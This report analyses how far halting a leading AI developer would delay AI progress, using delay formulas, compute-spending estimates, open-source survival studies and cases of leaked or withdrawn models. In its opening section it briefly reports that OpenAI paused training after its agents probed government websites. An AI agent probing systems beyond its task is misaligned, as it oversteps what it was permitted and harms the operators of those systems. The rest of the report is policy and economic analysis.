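# Does stopping one AI developer delay the technology when code and research are public?

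## What is being interrupted, and what would count as a delay?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They rely partly on public work, since researchers publish papers, programmers share code, and some developers let anyone download a finished model. If one company stops, by choice or because a court or government forces it to, other teams still have much of what they need to continue, so the technology may not arrive any later.

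Suppose the leading developer, the one whose best model is at the frontier (the highest capability that any developer has reached), stops work tomorrow. Its next model was six months away. If a competitor was a few weeks behind, the world may get an equally good model only a few weeks later than it would have. But if the competitor had been taking many of its ideas from the leader, the delay could be a good deal longer.

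The question became practical in 2026. OpenAI paused development twice within three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. US lawmakers also stepped up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, an August 2026 article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website.

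### The parts of an AI project

To train a modern AI model, engineers set up a large network of simple processing units and feed it examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. The weights are the numbers that record those strengths, and together with a short program that runs them they make up a working model. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage of training uses the most compute and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A later stage, which adapts the model to its uses, needs less compute and a lot of human labour.

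The training run that produces the released model accounts for a small part of what a developer spends on compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put OpenAI's research and development compute for 2024 at about $5 billion, of which final runs took roughly a tenth. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimated 23% and 12%. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. The sample is only three companies, and the figures measure spending, not calculation. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculation, because research jobs tend to leave chips idle more often. Still, developers seem to spend most of their compute budget learning what works, and a competitor who picks up that knowledge could match the result for a fraction of the original cost.

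An AI project therefore has more parts than the model its customers see:

| Part | What it includes | Public at a leading developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Written ideas | Papers, technical reports, internal notes on experiments | Partly; the internal notes stay private |
| Code | Programs that prepare data, train the model and run it | Mostly private, though it builds on public software libraries |
| Weights | The numbers that training produces | Private for a closed model, public for an open-weight one |
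| Data | Training text and images, human feedback, artificial examples | Rarely |
| Compute | Chips, or contracts to rent them | Nobody can copy it, but others can rent or buy it |
| Staff | People and their tacit knowledge | No; it moves when they move |
| Money | Cash, investors' commitments, revenue | No |

A closed model is available only through its developer's service or licensed partners. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing the work and do not write down. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) lists tacit knowledge among the components of an AI model, alongside code and data, and describes it as often very helpful and sometimes necessary for training advanced models.

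Compute, staff and money differ from the other parts because only one developer can use them at a time. But they can move to another developer, and much of the compute never belonged to the original one. The research group Epoch AI found that OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI compute in 2024 and rented what it used from cloud companies. A later Epoch AI estimate put OpenAI's commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, and by then the rocket company SpaceX was renting out data-centre capacity to both Anthropic and Google. If a tenant this large stopped paying, the chips would still be there, and its competitors would be the most likely to rent them.

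A stopped developer's finances are more fragile. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counts $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in compute commitments in the company's filing for a stock market listing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure and took in $16.3 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Such a developer can survive a short halt. A long halt that also shut down its products would cut off the income it needs to meet those commitments, and its customers would spend their money elsewhere. This report uses "redeployment" to mean the movement of a stopped developer's staff, chips, money and customers to other developers, which can speed up those developers' work.

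### What each kind of release lets others do

An AI developer can publish a paper, code, weights or training data, in almost any combination, and each gives outsiders something different. People often call a project simply "open" or "closed", which doesn't specify which of these the developer has released.

Readers of a paper learn which design worked and roughly how the team trained the model, which may save them months of false starts. They must still write the code, collect the data and pay for the training run.

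Inference code only runs a finished model, and a competent programmer can write a substitute. Training code is worth far more to a competitor, because a team with its own data and chips can use it to rebuild the design and train the model from beginning to end. If the developer also discloses its chosen settings, such as the number of layers in the network, others can skip an expensive search. In 2023, when Seger and colleagues wrote, few organisations other than large technology companies, states and well-funded start-ups had the compute to build frontier models from such a release.

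Anyone who has a model's weights and knows its design can run the model, or adapt it with some further training, using very little computing power. Weights preserve the capability a developer has already reached, but they do not contain the method that produced them, so they give much less help with the next model, which is the one at issue when a project stops. Weights are also easy to share, and a developer cannot recall them once they are out. Meta at first gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, but someone leaked them within about a week.

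With a model's training data, outsiders can see what it learned from and, if they also have its design and training code, train it again. Developers seldom release this data. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) criticises describing models as "open source" when only the weights are available, and calls for the complete release of the datasets, the code that processed them, the training and testing code, and the documentation.

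Few models meet that standard. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) gives OLMo and Tülu 3, from the research institute Ai2, as examples of full release. It classes DeepSeek-R1, Meta's LLaMA-2 and the models of the French company Mistral as open-weight because their developers did not release the training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, takes a middle position by allowing developers to describe their data in sufficient detail without releasing all of it. This position remains contested.

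These differences determine what remains when a project stops. If Ai2 closed, another team with enough chips could take over OLMo's whole production process. If DeepSeek closed, its last model would stay in use, but other teams would have to work out for themselves much of how to train a better one. If the developer of a closed model shut down and turned off its servers, the public would lose the existing model too. Competitors would have the published papers, what they had learned from using the model, and the chance to hire the developer's staff.

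### Ways of stopping a developer

The cause of an interruption matters because it determines which of these parts stay together.

A voluntary pause leaves nearly everything in place. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company delayed some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and its largest planned run for longer, while continuing smaller-scale training and evaluations. A team in that position can restart quickly, and some of its work during the pause will contribute to the next model.

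The effect of a court or government order depends on its wording. An order that forbids training above a certain size works much like a pause, except that the company cannot choose when to resume. An order to break up the company, delete its weights or hand over its technology dismantles the project.

Bankruptcy breaks up a project but destroys little of it. Creditors sell the code and weights to the highest bidder, cloud companies rent the chips to someone else, and the staff find new jobs, many presumably with competitors. In a mass departure, the company keeps its code, weights, contracts and cash but loses the people who knew how to use them. That may hurt the company badly but slow the field very little, provided those people continue the same work elsewhere.

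Sabotage by a hostile state is the one case in which assets may be destroyed completely. An attacker could wreck a data centre or corrupt stored weights, and competitors could not then use them. Published papers would survive, as would the staff's knowledge unless the attack also targeted the staff.

These distinctions become less clear the longer an interruption lasts. Employees will wait through two idle weeks, but employees, customers and lenders are all unlikely to wait two years, so a long enough pause or ban breaks up the project much as a bankruptcy would.

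### Three meanings of delay

Arguments about whether a stop "worked" often go wrong because the two sides have different delays in mind. There are at least three:

- **Delay to the project**: how much later the stopped developer itself reaches the capability it was working towards. If it never resumes, this delay has no end.
- **Frontier delay**: how much later the world reaches that capability, whoever gets there first.
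- **Delay in wide availability**: how much later people outside the leading companies can use the capability freely, for instance through an open-weight model.

Some invented dates show how much these can differ. Without a stop, the leading developer would reach some capability in June. The runner-up, the most capable developer that keeps working after the leader stops, would reach it in September, and an open-weight developer would reach it the following January. If the leader stops for a year and the others carry on exactly as before, the project is twelve months late. The frontier is three months late, because the runner-up still reaches the capability in September. Wide availability is not delayed, because the open-weight developer still gets there in January. A company director, a safety official and a hospital that relies on downloadable models could therefore give accurate accounts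 of the same stop that seem to contradict one another.

Release dates can also cause confusion, because holding back a finished model makes customers wait for a capability its developer already has, while pausing training delays the capability itself. OpenAI did both in 2026. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that in September the company held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, about a week after pausing the training of its most advanced models.

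The time a capability normally takes to become widely available also matters. In a review of its 2025 findings, Epoch AI expected any capability that appears at the frontier to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. If that is right, even a stop that kept a capability from everyone for several months would be a large change relative to the usual lag.

### Delay compared with what?

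Measuring any of these delays requires a counterfactual, which is an estimate of how events would have gone without the interruption. Suppose the runner-up does reach the capability in September, three months after the leader would have. The September date can be observed, but the June date is an estimate, and any error in it changes the measured delay by the same amount. If the leader's next model would have slipped to August anyway, as ambitious projects often do, the frontier delay would be one month.

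Comparing progress before and after the stop does not show whether the stop caused a delay. The frontier keeps moving after almost any interruption, so a new record soon afterwards does not rule out a delay, because the record might have fallen sooner without the stop. A lull could also have come from a chip shortage that would have slowed the leader as well.

The counterfactual also differs between groups. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) analyzes a developer deciding whether to release a finished model. Withholding it delays only those who have no other route to something comparable. Such routes include building a substitute, stealing the weights, waiting for a competitor's release, and distillation, which means training one's own model on the outputs of a more capable one. In Commey's model, each route succeeds at a constant yearly rate, λ, and the rates add up, so an actor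 with several routes waits on average 1/(λ₁ + λ₂ + …) years. For illustration, Commey assumes a total rate of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, which gives average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

The same arithmetic applies to stopping a developer. Stopping one of two equally fast developers doubles the average wait, while stopping one of ten lengthens it by about 11%. By this calculation, stopping one team causes less delay when more teams are near the frontier.

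But the formula holds only if the routes are independent, and Commey says the model assumes no shock hits several of them at once. Stopping the leader could be such a shock, because a competitor that looks like a separate route to the next model may still depend on the leader's papers, the outputs of the leader's models, or the leader's demonstration that something can be done.

The two opposed answers to the question differ on how one company's halt affects the others. On one view the others take over, so the halt, in the words of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else. On the other, losing the leader slows everyone, because the companies behind it had avoided much of the cost of finding out what works by learning from it.

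## How can the length of the delay be worked out?

A simple formula covers both answers by combining how far behind the other developers were with how fast they move after the stop. The model below is illustrative, and most of its inputs are guesses, but it helps show which guesses matter.

### From a gap and a pace to a delay

Let g be the gap between the leader and the runner-up, in months of frontier progress. Let r be the pace, which is the frontier's speed after the stop as a fraction of its speed before. Let x be the number of months from the stop until some capability would have arrived if nobody had stopped.

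On the day of the stop, the runner-up is g months of progress short of the leader's position, and the capability lies x months of progress beyond that position. The runner-up therefore has x + g months of progress to make, counted at the old speed. At pace r this takes (x + g)/r months. Since the capability was due after x months, the frontier delay is:

delay = (x + g)/r − x

For a capability that was two years away (x = 24) and a runner-up one month behind (g = 1), the formula gives:

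| Pace after the stop (r) | Months until the capability arrives | Frontier delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 23.8 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 25 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 31.25 | 7.25 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 26 |

If the other developers keep up the old speed, the capability arrives one month late. If they manage only four-fifths of that speed, it arrives more than seven months late. If the stop somehow made them 5% faster, it would arrive about six days early.

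The delay has two parts, g/r from the gap and x(1 − r)/r from the slowdown. At r = 0.8, the gap contributes 1.25 months and the slowdown 6. Only the slowdown's part grows with x, and the two parts are equal when x = g/(1 − r), which is five months here. The delay to a model due next month therefore depends mostly on how close the runner-up is, but for a capability several years away, a modest change of pace matters more.

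With a larger gap, the slowdown takes longer to become the main source of delay, but it eventually does. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones. If every closed developer stopped and open-weight teams carried on at r = 0.8, the slowdown would add more delay than the gap for anything more than 20 months away.

### What sets the pace

Let s be the stopped developer's share of the world's frontier research effort, and let ρ be the fraction of the stopped developer's effort that moves to other developers. The world's effort then falls by a fraction s(1 − ρ), to 1 − s(1 − ρ) of its previous level.

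Losing 30% of the effort would slow progress by 30% only if every team's work added something that no other team was finding. In practice competitors run many of the same experiments, so some of the lost work was duplicate work. A common way to allow for this is to raise the remaining effort to a power λ (lambda) between 0 and 1:

r = (1 − s(1 − ρ))^λ

Suppose the stopped developer did 30% of the research and λ is 0.5, so the pace of progress is the square root of the remaining research effort. If none of the developer's effort moves elsewhere, 0.7 of the total remains, the pace drops to about 0.84 of its original rate, and the capability that was two years away arrives 5.9 months late. If 70% of its effort moves to competitors, 0.91 of the total remains, the pace is about 0.95, and the delay falls to 2.2 months.

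The pace r can exceed 1 only if ρ exceeds 1. With these values of s and λ, r = 1.05 needs a ρ of about 1.34. The stopped developer's staff, chips and money would have to produce a third more research elsewhere than they did before, or its exit would have to attract new investment on that scale.

A share of 30% is realistic for the largest developer, at least by compute. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used computing power equal to 1.74 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 28% of the total for the five large American developers it tracked. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10% to 15%. With that lower share and no redeployment, the delay falls to between 2.4 and 3.1 months. But the lower share is probably too low here, because much of the world's AI compute is used for tasks such as choosing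 which posts and advertisements people see. The 28% figure leaves out everyone outside the five companies. Both estimates include chips that serve customers, which made up about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and neither counts researchers.

### How much does parallel research overlap?

The exponent λ comes from the economics of growth. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for technological progress, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write as:

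(1/A)(dA/dt) = θA^(−β)I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of A, the level of technology. On the right, I is research input, θ is a constant, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and λ measures how much progress speeds up when more research happens at the same time. Doubling the research input doubles the growth rate if λ = 1 and raises it by about 41% if λ = 0.5.

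Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call the loss from overlap the "stepping on toes" effect. Two teams may make the same discovery without knowing of each other, or they may race for it, as companies do for a patent. Jones and Williams calculate that λ is at least about 0.5, using cautious figures for the return on research (30%), research spending (2.2% of output) and productivity growth (1.25% a year). They also cite an earlier estimate of 0.2, but distrust it because it relies on patent counts.

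Later work gives the low figure more support. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled the published estimates and found an average of about 0.2. They also found some evidence of publication bias, and higher values in studies that measured research by the number of workers. Erdil and colleagues are more doubtful about such estimates in general, because it is often unclear which inputs to count, and in many practical cases no measure of research input predicts progress significantly better than assuming λ = 0, which would mean that research effort makes no difference.

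The choice matters a good deal. With s = 0.3, x = 24 and g = 1, the delay in months is:

| λ | 70% of the effort moves to others | None of it moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 11.7 |

None of these estimates is about AI research, for which there is little evidence. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), an experiment with automated research, three groups of AI agents working in parallel wrote 120 papers and reached 79.8% accuracy on their task, while one group working alone wrote 40 papers and reached 78.2%. The three groups reached intermediate scores sooner, but they sometimes tested similar ideas without knowing it, and tripling the work raised final accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points. Rival companies that keep their results secret presumably duplicate more work than agents that can read one another's papers.

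There may also be a limit on how much research can usefully happen at once, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, however many researchers are available (Trammell 2026, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*). If AI research were already at that limit, removing one developer would cause almost no delay. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers and equipment has usually held research back more, but says the question has "barely been studied" for AI.

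My own inclination would be to use 0.5 only as a middle value, since λ also treats every team's work as interchangeable.

The leading developer's work may overlap less with other teams' work, because the leader is the first to try things that the rest then copy. If so, stopping the leader would delay the technology by more than its share of the effort suggests.

### How long does a slowdown last?

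The formula keeps r fixed throughout the stop, which overstates very long delays. In the Jones equation, a one-off loss of effort slows progress most at the start, because total effort keeps growing and a field that has fallen behind its old path still has easier ideas left to find. If effort grows at a steady rate, the delay from the slowdown levels off at the time the remaining effort takes to grow back to its old size. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If research effort grew that fast, the other developers would make up a 30% loss in about four months, which is also the most the slowdown could add to the delay. For a capability five years away, the fixed-pace formula with λ = 0.5 would add almost twelve months.

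The delay would have no such limit if the stop slowed the growth of effort, for instance by frightening investors. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate. That length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length, so two years of progress would take four, even with no gap. The result depends on the assumption that better algorithms require more compute for experiments.

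### Temporary pauses, and developers behind the leader

If the leader pauses for p months and then resumes at its old speed, it reaches every later capability p months late. If the pause doesn't affect the runner-up, it reaches each capability g months after the leader would have without the pause. The world has the capability as soon as either of them does, so the frontier delay is at most the smaller of p and g. That is why the year-long stop in the earlier example delayed the frontier by only three months. A two-week pause would delay it by at most two weeks. If all the competitors pause too, g no longer limits the delay, which can reach the full p.

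The delay may be shorter still, because the work a developer does during a pause and the new chips it receives can help it develop faster afterward. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a developer whose compute doubles every six months and whose research speed rises with the square root of its research compute. After a year's pause, it has four times the compute and can work twice as fast as it would have at the same stage without the pause. On those assumptions, a one-year pause at the start of an 18-month stretch of development delays its completion by only about five months. The developer must keep receiving chips during the pause, which is more likely if its products stay on sale.

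Stopping a developer that isn't in the lead creates no gap, because the leader carries on. The delay is then x/r − x and comes entirely from the slower pace of research. For a developer with a tenth of the research effort, λ = 0.5 and a capability two years away, the delay is 1.3 months if none of that effort moves elsewhere, and about eleven days if 70% of it does.

### What the formula leaves out

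The largest omission is that competitors learn from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a follower advances through its own research and through ideas that spread from the leader in proportion to the gap between them. If the leader halts, the follower gains less from the leader's ideas as the gap narrows, so its progress slows as it catches up. In the paper's main scenario, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up.

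Gan took both figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not measurements. Gan then worked backwards from them to find how much of its progress the follower must have been getting from the leader. In the simplest version of the model, which assumes constant research speeds, the share is 80%. After catching up, the follower would have only its own research and would move at about a fifth of its old speed, so progress that would have taken two years would take almost ten. Growing compute or a third developer with its own ideas would shorten this. But if r is near 0.2, a short delay becomes a very long one, so how much followers really depend on leaders is one of the most important unknowns.

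AI that speeds up AI research also complicates the inputs. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked how strong this feedback must be for progress to accelerate without growth in staff or chips. They calculated that each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived, and they think it has been rising.

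Even below that threshold, a leader whose researchers use the best model does a larger share of the world's effective research than its share of chips suggests, so s should be higher. Redeployment also recovers less, because a competitor that rents the leader's chips will run a weaker model on them. When progress is accelerating, the same number of months covers a larger difference in capability. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts, and it covers the second half of that range in the last three months. A runner-up three months behind would be halfway through the range when the leader reached the end.

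## What can another team take over from public code, papers and weights?

Suppose the developer of an open-weight model stops work, and a second team with money and good engineers decides to continue the project. The team copies the code, gets the weights running, reads the paper to learn how the developer trained the model, rebuilds whatever the developer never published, and looks for enough chips to train a better model. Copying the code and getting the weights running may take only a few days, but the remaining steps can take months and account for nearly all of the cost.

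### From a copy to a working project

Most developers who publish code do so on GitHub, a website where anyone can make a personal copy of a project, called a fork, and continue from there. A programmer who downloads a project normally gets the history of its changes too, so people who have worked on it usually have complete copies. For AI models, though, the original training code often isn't public. A team that takes over a project also can't edit the original project page without the owner's permission, so it has to persuade users to move to its fork, which is a minor nuisance.

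To run public weights, a team mostly needs hardware, because the download usually includes everything else. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, a volunteer account named *backups* keeps a copy of DeepSeek-R1-0528, which has 685 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up 685 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least nine chips, and in practice probably two servers with eight chips each. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, those servers cost about $420,000 a year. A medium-sized company could afford that, and it is less than a thousandth of the roughly $500 million that OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024, according to Denain and Wu's estimates.

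The team gets the recipe from the paper, along with test scores it should be able to match. Papers include much less about failed experiments or why the developer chose one setting over another. The team must repeat some of that work, which could be expensive because developers seem to spend most of their compute on things other than final training runs.

Data is often the largest gap. Public collections of web text can replace much of the raw material, but the team has to work out again what to filter out and how much of each remaining source to use. It must also replace the human ratings and practice tasks used in the later stages of training, either by paying people to produce them or by generating them with the downloaded model, which is a form of distillation. Mistakes in the new data may not show up until the team has trained a model on it, so they can waste chip time as well as wages.

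The team also needs software that divides training among thousands of chips, saves progress regularly and restarts the run when a chip fails. Public libraries do much of this. But adapting them to a particular data centre takes practice, and a team that has never trained a large model will probably lose weeks to breakdowns that an experienced one would avoid.

The new team also needs compute, which the public files don't provide. If the stopped developer has given up its rented chips, the new team can bid for them, but so can every established AI company. Those companies already have training code, data and experienced staff, so they need the abandoned project least. A university group or small start-up would gain far more from the project's files but usually can't afford the compute to train a larger model with them.

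### How often someone takes over

Often nobody continues a project, even when its code is public and anyone may legally do so. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,932 popular GitHub projects in six programming languages. For each project, it identified the smallest group of developers who were the main authors of at least half of the files. It counted the project as abandoned if everyone in that group had left, meaning that each person's last contribution came at least a year before the project's latest change. An abandoned project survived if at least one new developer later became a main author.

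By these definitions, 315 projects (16%) lost their main developers, and 128 of those (41%) survived. A single newcomer or former occasional contributor rescued 86% of the survivors. The new developer arrived within a year in 64% of the rescues and in the second year in another 23%. The median project that nobody rescued still received 126 further changes, all from minor contributors, compared with 505 for the median survivor.

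A larger study, *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024), applied the same approach to 36,464 projects, many with a small following, and found a lower survival rate. About 90% had lost all their main developers at least once, and 27% of those attracted a new main developer.

The difference between 16% and 90% seems too large for popularity alone to explain, and the studies' different definitions of abandonment may account for part of it. Avelino and colleagues measured absence against a project's latest change, so a project where everybody stopped at the same time would not count as abandoned. Nourry and colleagues appear to have counted as absent any developer who made no contribution for a year, which would include projects where all work stopped. If so, the 41% applies to popular projects where somebody was still contributing, and the 27% is closer to an ordinary project's chance of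 surviving. The studies also disagree about which projects survive. In the earlier study, the survivors were younger and had fewer changes than the other projects, while in the later one they were older and had more.

A well-known AI model would probably do better than either figure, at least in being kept running. Avelino and colleagues surveyed 33 of the developers who had rescued projects, and about half of those who gave a reason said they used the software themselves. Many companies build products on open-weight models, so they would have the same motive, and they have paid staff to do the work. The most common obstacle in the survey was lack of time, followed by lack of access to the main repository, and a company can overcome both.

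But these rescues took few resources, since one person can maintain a programming library in the evenings. No volunteer can train a frontier model that way. In 59% of the rescued projects, at least one of the new main developers had also contributed before the original ones left. A team that takes over an AI project from its public files alone has no such person unless it hires one.

### Releases that outlived their withdrawal

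Developers have in several cases tried to withdraw a model after releasing it. In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft published a language model called WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten to run the required tests for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded it, and Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* reports that they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. The hosting company OctoAI had started offering the model just before Microsoft withdrew it, and later published its own toxicity results. Another host, Novita AI, still listed the model in October 2025.

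Something similar happened with VibeVoice, Microsoft's system for generating long conversations in realistic voices. Microsoft released it on 25 August 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the material. On 5 September Microsoft (2025) announced that it had removed the text-to-speech code after finding people using it in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". Volunteers had already made a backup, and within a day they had published unofficial code for training the model further. AEmotion Studio maintains a copy of the VibeVoice family that includes the removed code, which the studio took from a community fork.

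Users can also preserve banned models on a large scale. In May 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, announced a ban on models designed to imitate real people's appearance. 404 Media reported that its users organised to archive these models and moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

In the most prominent case of 2026, Anthropic exposed the source code of Claude Code, its AI programming tool, on 31 March. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) traces the leak to a debugging file that Anthropic had accidentally included in a routine update. The file pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 source files on the company's cloud storage, and copies appeared across GitHub within hours. According to heise online's *Claude Code Leak*, the code was spreading before Anthropic noticed the error. Fortune (2026) reports that the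 company had made a similar mistake in February 2025, when an early version of the same tool exposed its code.

Anthropic responded with takedown requests under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that lets copyright holders ask websites to remove copies of their work. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that GitHub disabled about 8,100 projects, many of them legitimate forks of material that Anthropic had made public. Within hours the company narrowed its request to one project and 96 forks, and GitHub restored the others.

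A Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, rewrote the core of the program in another programming language overnight, using Codex, OpenAI's competing tool. Jin published the result as Claw-Code. A month later it was still online, and no court had decided whether it infringed Anthropic's copyright. If one person with an AI tool can rewrite the core of a commercial product in a night, missing code is probably a smaller obstacle to taking over a project than it was a few years ago, at least when there is an original to work from.

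The leak of Anthropic's code showed competitors how the company had built a successful coding agent and which features it planned to add. It did not include the weights of the Claude models that the tool runs on. Anyone with the code could imitate the tool, but they still needed a model to run it with, either through Anthropic's paid service or from a substitute. By contrast, people kept the weights of WizardLM-2 and could use the model without Microsoft's help.

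### Why nobody can recall released weights

Downloaded weights are ordinary files that anyone who has them can use without an internet connection or further contact with the developer. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions that the company ran the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on its own infrastructure. That copy would have kept working even if GLM's developer had shut down that day.

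To recall a model, a developer would have to find every copy, including those on private computers and in other countries. Legal requests affect only the websites that receive them. GitHub announced in *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) that it would not automatically disable a project's forks unless the takedown notice explicitly included them. A website could search for files identical to the banned ones, but it would miss weights that a user had stored in a more compact format or trained slightly further, and these work almost as well.

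Takedowns still have some effect. Jenkins reports that GitHub received 2,661 DMCA notices in 2025, which affected 47,288 projects, or about 18 per notice. Removing a model from the best-known websites makes it harder to find, and cautious companies will probably avoid a model its maker has disowned. The reports on these withdrawals show that copies remained available, but not how many people kept using them, because none compares the number of users before and after.

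China's government seems to accept that it can't take back what is already public. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft excludes technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry proposed a simpler licensing procedure for other open-source exports.

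The draft could matter more for models that do not exist yet. It covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology. The same article cites a July Reuters report that Chinese officials had talked to companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. If China did this, teams elsewhere would keep the Chinese models they had already downloaded but could no longer count on getting new ones.

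### Keeping a model and building its successor

With the weights and suitable servers, a team can keep using a model for as long as it likes. It can also improve the model, sometimes faster than the original developer does. Microsoft's researchers, for example, made WizardLM-2 by further training Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from Mistral. According to OctoAI, Microsoft announced WizardLM-2 on a Monday, and Mistral released its own version trained to follow instructions later that week. Microsoft was able to release first because it didn't have to build the underlying model.

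Building a successor that advances the frontier is a much larger job. The following example, with mostly invented numbers, shows roughly how much the old weights help. Suppose a developer used 100 units of compute on its current model, with 10 going to the final training run (about OpenAI's share in 2024) and 90 to experiments and other preparation. The successor will need 300 units. The developer has 25 units a month, so it would finish in 12 months.

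The developer then stops, and an inexperienced team with the same number of chips takes over. If it has nothing from the old project, it must first repeat the original 100 units of work, for a total of 400 units, or 16 months. If it has the weights, it can skip the old final run but not the 90 units of experiments, because it cannot tell from the weights what the developer learned from those experiments. The total is then 390 units, or 15.6 months. If it also has the training code, the data and full records of the experiments, it can start where the developer stopped and finish in 12 months.

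Weights help more if the new team doesn't need a new base model, which is the result of the first and largest stage of training. Suppose that half of every budget goes on this stage, and that the team keeps the old base and redoes only the later stages to build the successor. The new work is then 150 units. With the weights, the team can skip all the developer's work on the old base and has only 45 units of old experiments to repeat.

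| What the team has from the old project | Months to a successor with a new base | Months to a successor on the old base |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 10 |
| Weights only | 15.6 | 7.8 |
| Weights, code, data and experiment records | 12 | 6 |

If the successor needs a new base, the weights save 0.4 months, a tenth of what a complete release would save. If the team can keep the old base, the weights save 2.2 months, more than half of what a complete release would save. The times in the last column are shorter, but they are for a successor on the old base, which would probably be a smaller advance.

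The first result depends on how much of the budget the final run takes. At 23%, the estimate for MiniMax, the weights would save 0.9 months instead of 0.4. The example also leaves out the old model's use as a tool for writing code and practice tasks for the new one. This could be very useful to a team with no other capable model. An established competitor has less to gain, since it already has a similar model and has done most of the early experiments.

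These months correspond to the gap, g, in the formula for frontier delay. The gap is how far the next developer is from being able to build something better than the leader's model. When a leader publishes its weights, everyone else can immediately use a model as good as the leader's, but this only narrows the gap. In the example, a team with nothing is four months behind the stopped developer. The weights reduce this to 3.6 months if the successor needs a new base, and to 1.8 if it doesn't.

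These times are all for a new team with as many chips as the old one. With a tenth of the chips and nothing else changed, a team with only the weights would need 13 years to build a successor on a new base, and a team with the complete release would still need ten.

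## How quickly do other developers catch up?

Established AI companies have the chips and staff that a newcomer lacks, and they have often matched a rival's best system within a few months, sometimes with a detailed paper to work from and sometimes knowing little more than that somebody had succeeded.

### Systems that other teams rebuilt

The table lists six matches to five well-known systems. Each time is measured from the announcement of the original to the release of the match or, for Gopher, to the end of training.

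| Original | What outsiders had | Who matched it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, February 2019) | Paper, code to run the model, smaller versions | OpenGPT-2, by two students | 6 months |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, May 2020) | Detailed paper | Gopher, by DeepMind | 7 months |
| GPT-3 | Detailed paper | OPT-175B, by Meta | 23 months |
| AlphaFold 3 (Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, May 2024) | Paper, restricted website | Chai-1, by the start-up Chai Discovery | 4 months |
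| o1-preview (OpenAI, September 2024) | General description, paid access | DeepSeek-R1, by DeepSeek | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic, September 2026) | Paid access | Kimi K3.1 Pro, by Moonshot | 2 months |

OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that writes text, because it feared misuse. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, adapted the public training code of a similar model called Grover and collected web pages in the way OpenAI's paper described. They used about $50,000 of cloud computing and released OpenGPT-2 more than two months before OpenAI released its full model.

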